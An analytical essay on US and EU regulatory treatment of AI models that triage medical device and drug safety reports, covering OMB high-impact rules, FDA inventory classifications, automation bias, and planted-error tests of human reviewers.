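The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have their own guidance, which also concerns medicines. According to CIOMS, the EMA's 2024 reflection paper singles out AI uses that affect patient safety ("high patient risk") and those that substantially affect a regulator's decision ("high regulatory impact"). The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. In January 2026, the two agencies set common principles for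 AI in medicine development, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026).

The FDA's draft rates a model's risk by how much its output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. An office could apply the same reasoning to device reports. Missing a lethal pump fault is serious however the office uses the model. The model's influence is greatest if the office closes unflagged reports unread, and should be smaller if a person reads every report.

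Automation bias makes it hard to judge in advance how much a model's label will influence reviewers. An office that assumes the label has little influence because a person makes the final decision will underestimate the risk. The office would have to measure the influence by comparing reviewers who see the label with reviewers who do not.

A device manufacturer's reporting duties apply whatever software it uses to sort complaints. If a model wrongly sets aside a complaint about a death, the company is still responsible for the missing report. This responsibility gives the company a reason to check the model but doesn't specify how, and regulators may not learn of the failure for years.

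### Rules for US agencies' own tools

The FDA's own tools are subject to rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. These rules apply whether a report concerns a drug or a device, and they bind federal agencies but not manufacturers. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from OMB's director, sets out the current version.

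The strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as patient diagnosis and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. Sorting safety reports is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, so the FDA would have to apply the definition to that use.

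The memo says AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action", which aptly describes closing an unflagged report unread. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so adding a reviewer does not automatically exempt a tool.

It is less clear when a label becomes "a principal basis" for a reviewer's decision. Kupor (2026) gives a detailed answer for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which consulted OMB, but his answer is not an official OMB ruling. In his view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and justifies the decision from them. He considers it a principal basis if officials in practice approve the output without doing so, even if the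 procedure includes a human review.

The table applies this reasoning to device reports. It is an inference, since Kupor discusses only hiring.

| What happens to the report | What the decision rests on | Principal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| The system closes it unread | The score | Yes |
| A reviewer opens it and confirms the label without checking | The label | Yes |
| A reviewer reads it and gives reasons from the narrative | The narrative | Generally not |
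| The score only sets the reading order, and reviewers judge every report independently | The narrative | Generally not |

The FDA could still argue that closing one report has no significant effect on anyone's safety. That is true of most reports, but closing all 200 reports about the faulty pump software could have a significant effect.

An agency may also not know how often its officials confirm a label without checking it, because those decisions look the same in the record as careful ones. To address this, Kupor says the file should contain the official's own conclusion and cite the evidence for it. A rationale that merely restates the AI's does not count. For résumé screening, Kupor also wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling decisions, especially those that remove an applicant from consideration. The equivalent for device reports would be to sample those that the model removes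 from the reading queue.

If a use is high-impact, the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. The agency must also ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate it. This is one of the few requirements under which an agency might test whether human review works, for example by planting errors for reviewers to find. But Vought's memo prescribes no method or pass mark, so a short quiz about the software might be enough.

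Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. HHS planned for all its divisions to apply them by that date, according to JD Supra. The rules make exceptions for small, temporary pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An understaffed safety office might well argue that a time-consuming audit is such an impediment, though the agency would normally have to publish a summary of its reasons for the waiver.

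### How the FDA's screening tools were classed

Federal agencies list their uses of AI in an annual public inventory. The 2024 edition includes three FDA tools that do work similar to device triage. All three run in a computing environment named after the FDA's drug center, CDER:

- The tool for Field Alert Reports, in use since October 2024, rates reports of drug quality problems as low, medium or high risk. HHS describes it as decision support with a "Human-in-the-Loop".
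- HHS's *FAR-based Facility Signal Detection Tool* describes software that groups related problems in the same reports. Staff then triage and review them, and can open an inspection if necessary.
- HHS's *MedWatch Dashboard* describes a tool that looks for unusual patterns in reports to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, and summarises the comments. Review staff verify the results.

HHS classed all three as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting", the categories that agencies used at the time. The presence of a reviewer may have been part of the reason, but the entries do not explain the classification or give figures on how often staff disagree with the tools. If a reviewer trusts a "low" rating on a report about a contaminated drug, the rating can affect patients' safety even though a person made the decision.

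The same inventory listed two tools still in development (HHS, 2024). InfoViP was to support the analysis of adverse event reports, and the other tool was to use language models on vaccine reports.

These entries may be out of date. The "high-impact" category replaced the older ones in April 2025, and HHS has since published an inventory for fiscal 2025. The FDA may have reclassified, replaced or withdrawn any of the tools. Such changes are hard to trace because the new inventory has no identifying codes for individual entries, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The inventory also has few high-impact entries, although the number of AI uses at the FDA rose by 148% in a year (Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*).

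Some uses of AI may not have their own entry in an agency's inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to describe each use of off-the-shelf commercial software only if it is high-impact. For other uses of such software, agencies only have to certify that the listed types of use exist. A triage model built for the FDA would probably need an entry, but a reviewer's use of a general-purpose assistant to rank 50 reports might not appear in the inventory.

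The 2025 inventory contains some evidence on the link between staff cuts and AI. FedScoop found that HHS's Office for Civil Rights listed "staffing shortages" as the problem that two of its AI pilots were meant to address. Those pilots are for legal work and correspondence, so they do not show that the FDA uses AI to replace people who read safety reports.

### Whether a human reviewer can make a weak system look safe

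Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can then make matters worse by giving a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, because a person was supposed to catch the mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

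In the staffing example, the offices with 139, 69 and 35 reviewers would all satisfy a rule that a person must review every report, but their reviewers catch 50%, 20% and 4% of the urgent reports that the model labels routine. Even the smallest office could truthfully tell the public that a person opens every report. The FDA's statement that it reviews all the device reports it receives also doesn't show how many urgent reports its reviewers catch, whether or not they use a language model.

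One reply to Green is that a rule could require evidence of how well people review. Suppose each reviewer received 20 planted reports a year, all wrongly labeled "routine", and had to overrule at least 40% of those labels. If reviewers treated planted reports like real ones, the results would be as follows.

| Reviewers | Planted errors | Overruled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 2,780 | 1,390 (50%) | Pass |
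| 69 | 1,380 | 276 (20%) | Fail |
| 35 | 700 | 28 (4%) | Fail |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, so this rule would distinguish between offices that look the same under a rule that only requires a reviewer. Under Green's similar proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

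A pass mark would need the usual safeguards for planted errors, such as an outsider to choose the reports and a limit on how many correct labels reviewers overrule. The office should also bear the consequences of failing. If reviewers miss errors because they have 75 seconds per report, disciplining them would blame them for a staffing decision, the kind of evasion Green describes. Instead, the office might have to lower the model's threshold or give reviewers more time.

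Testing reviewers also doesn't show whether an office should use the model. The office with 69 reviewers fails the test, but it still misses fewer urgent reports than the full staff would without a model. If it had to switch the model off and could not hire anyone, it would probably miss more urgent reports than it does now. A rule could therefore harm patients if it relied only on planted errors and did not also compare total misses with and without the model.
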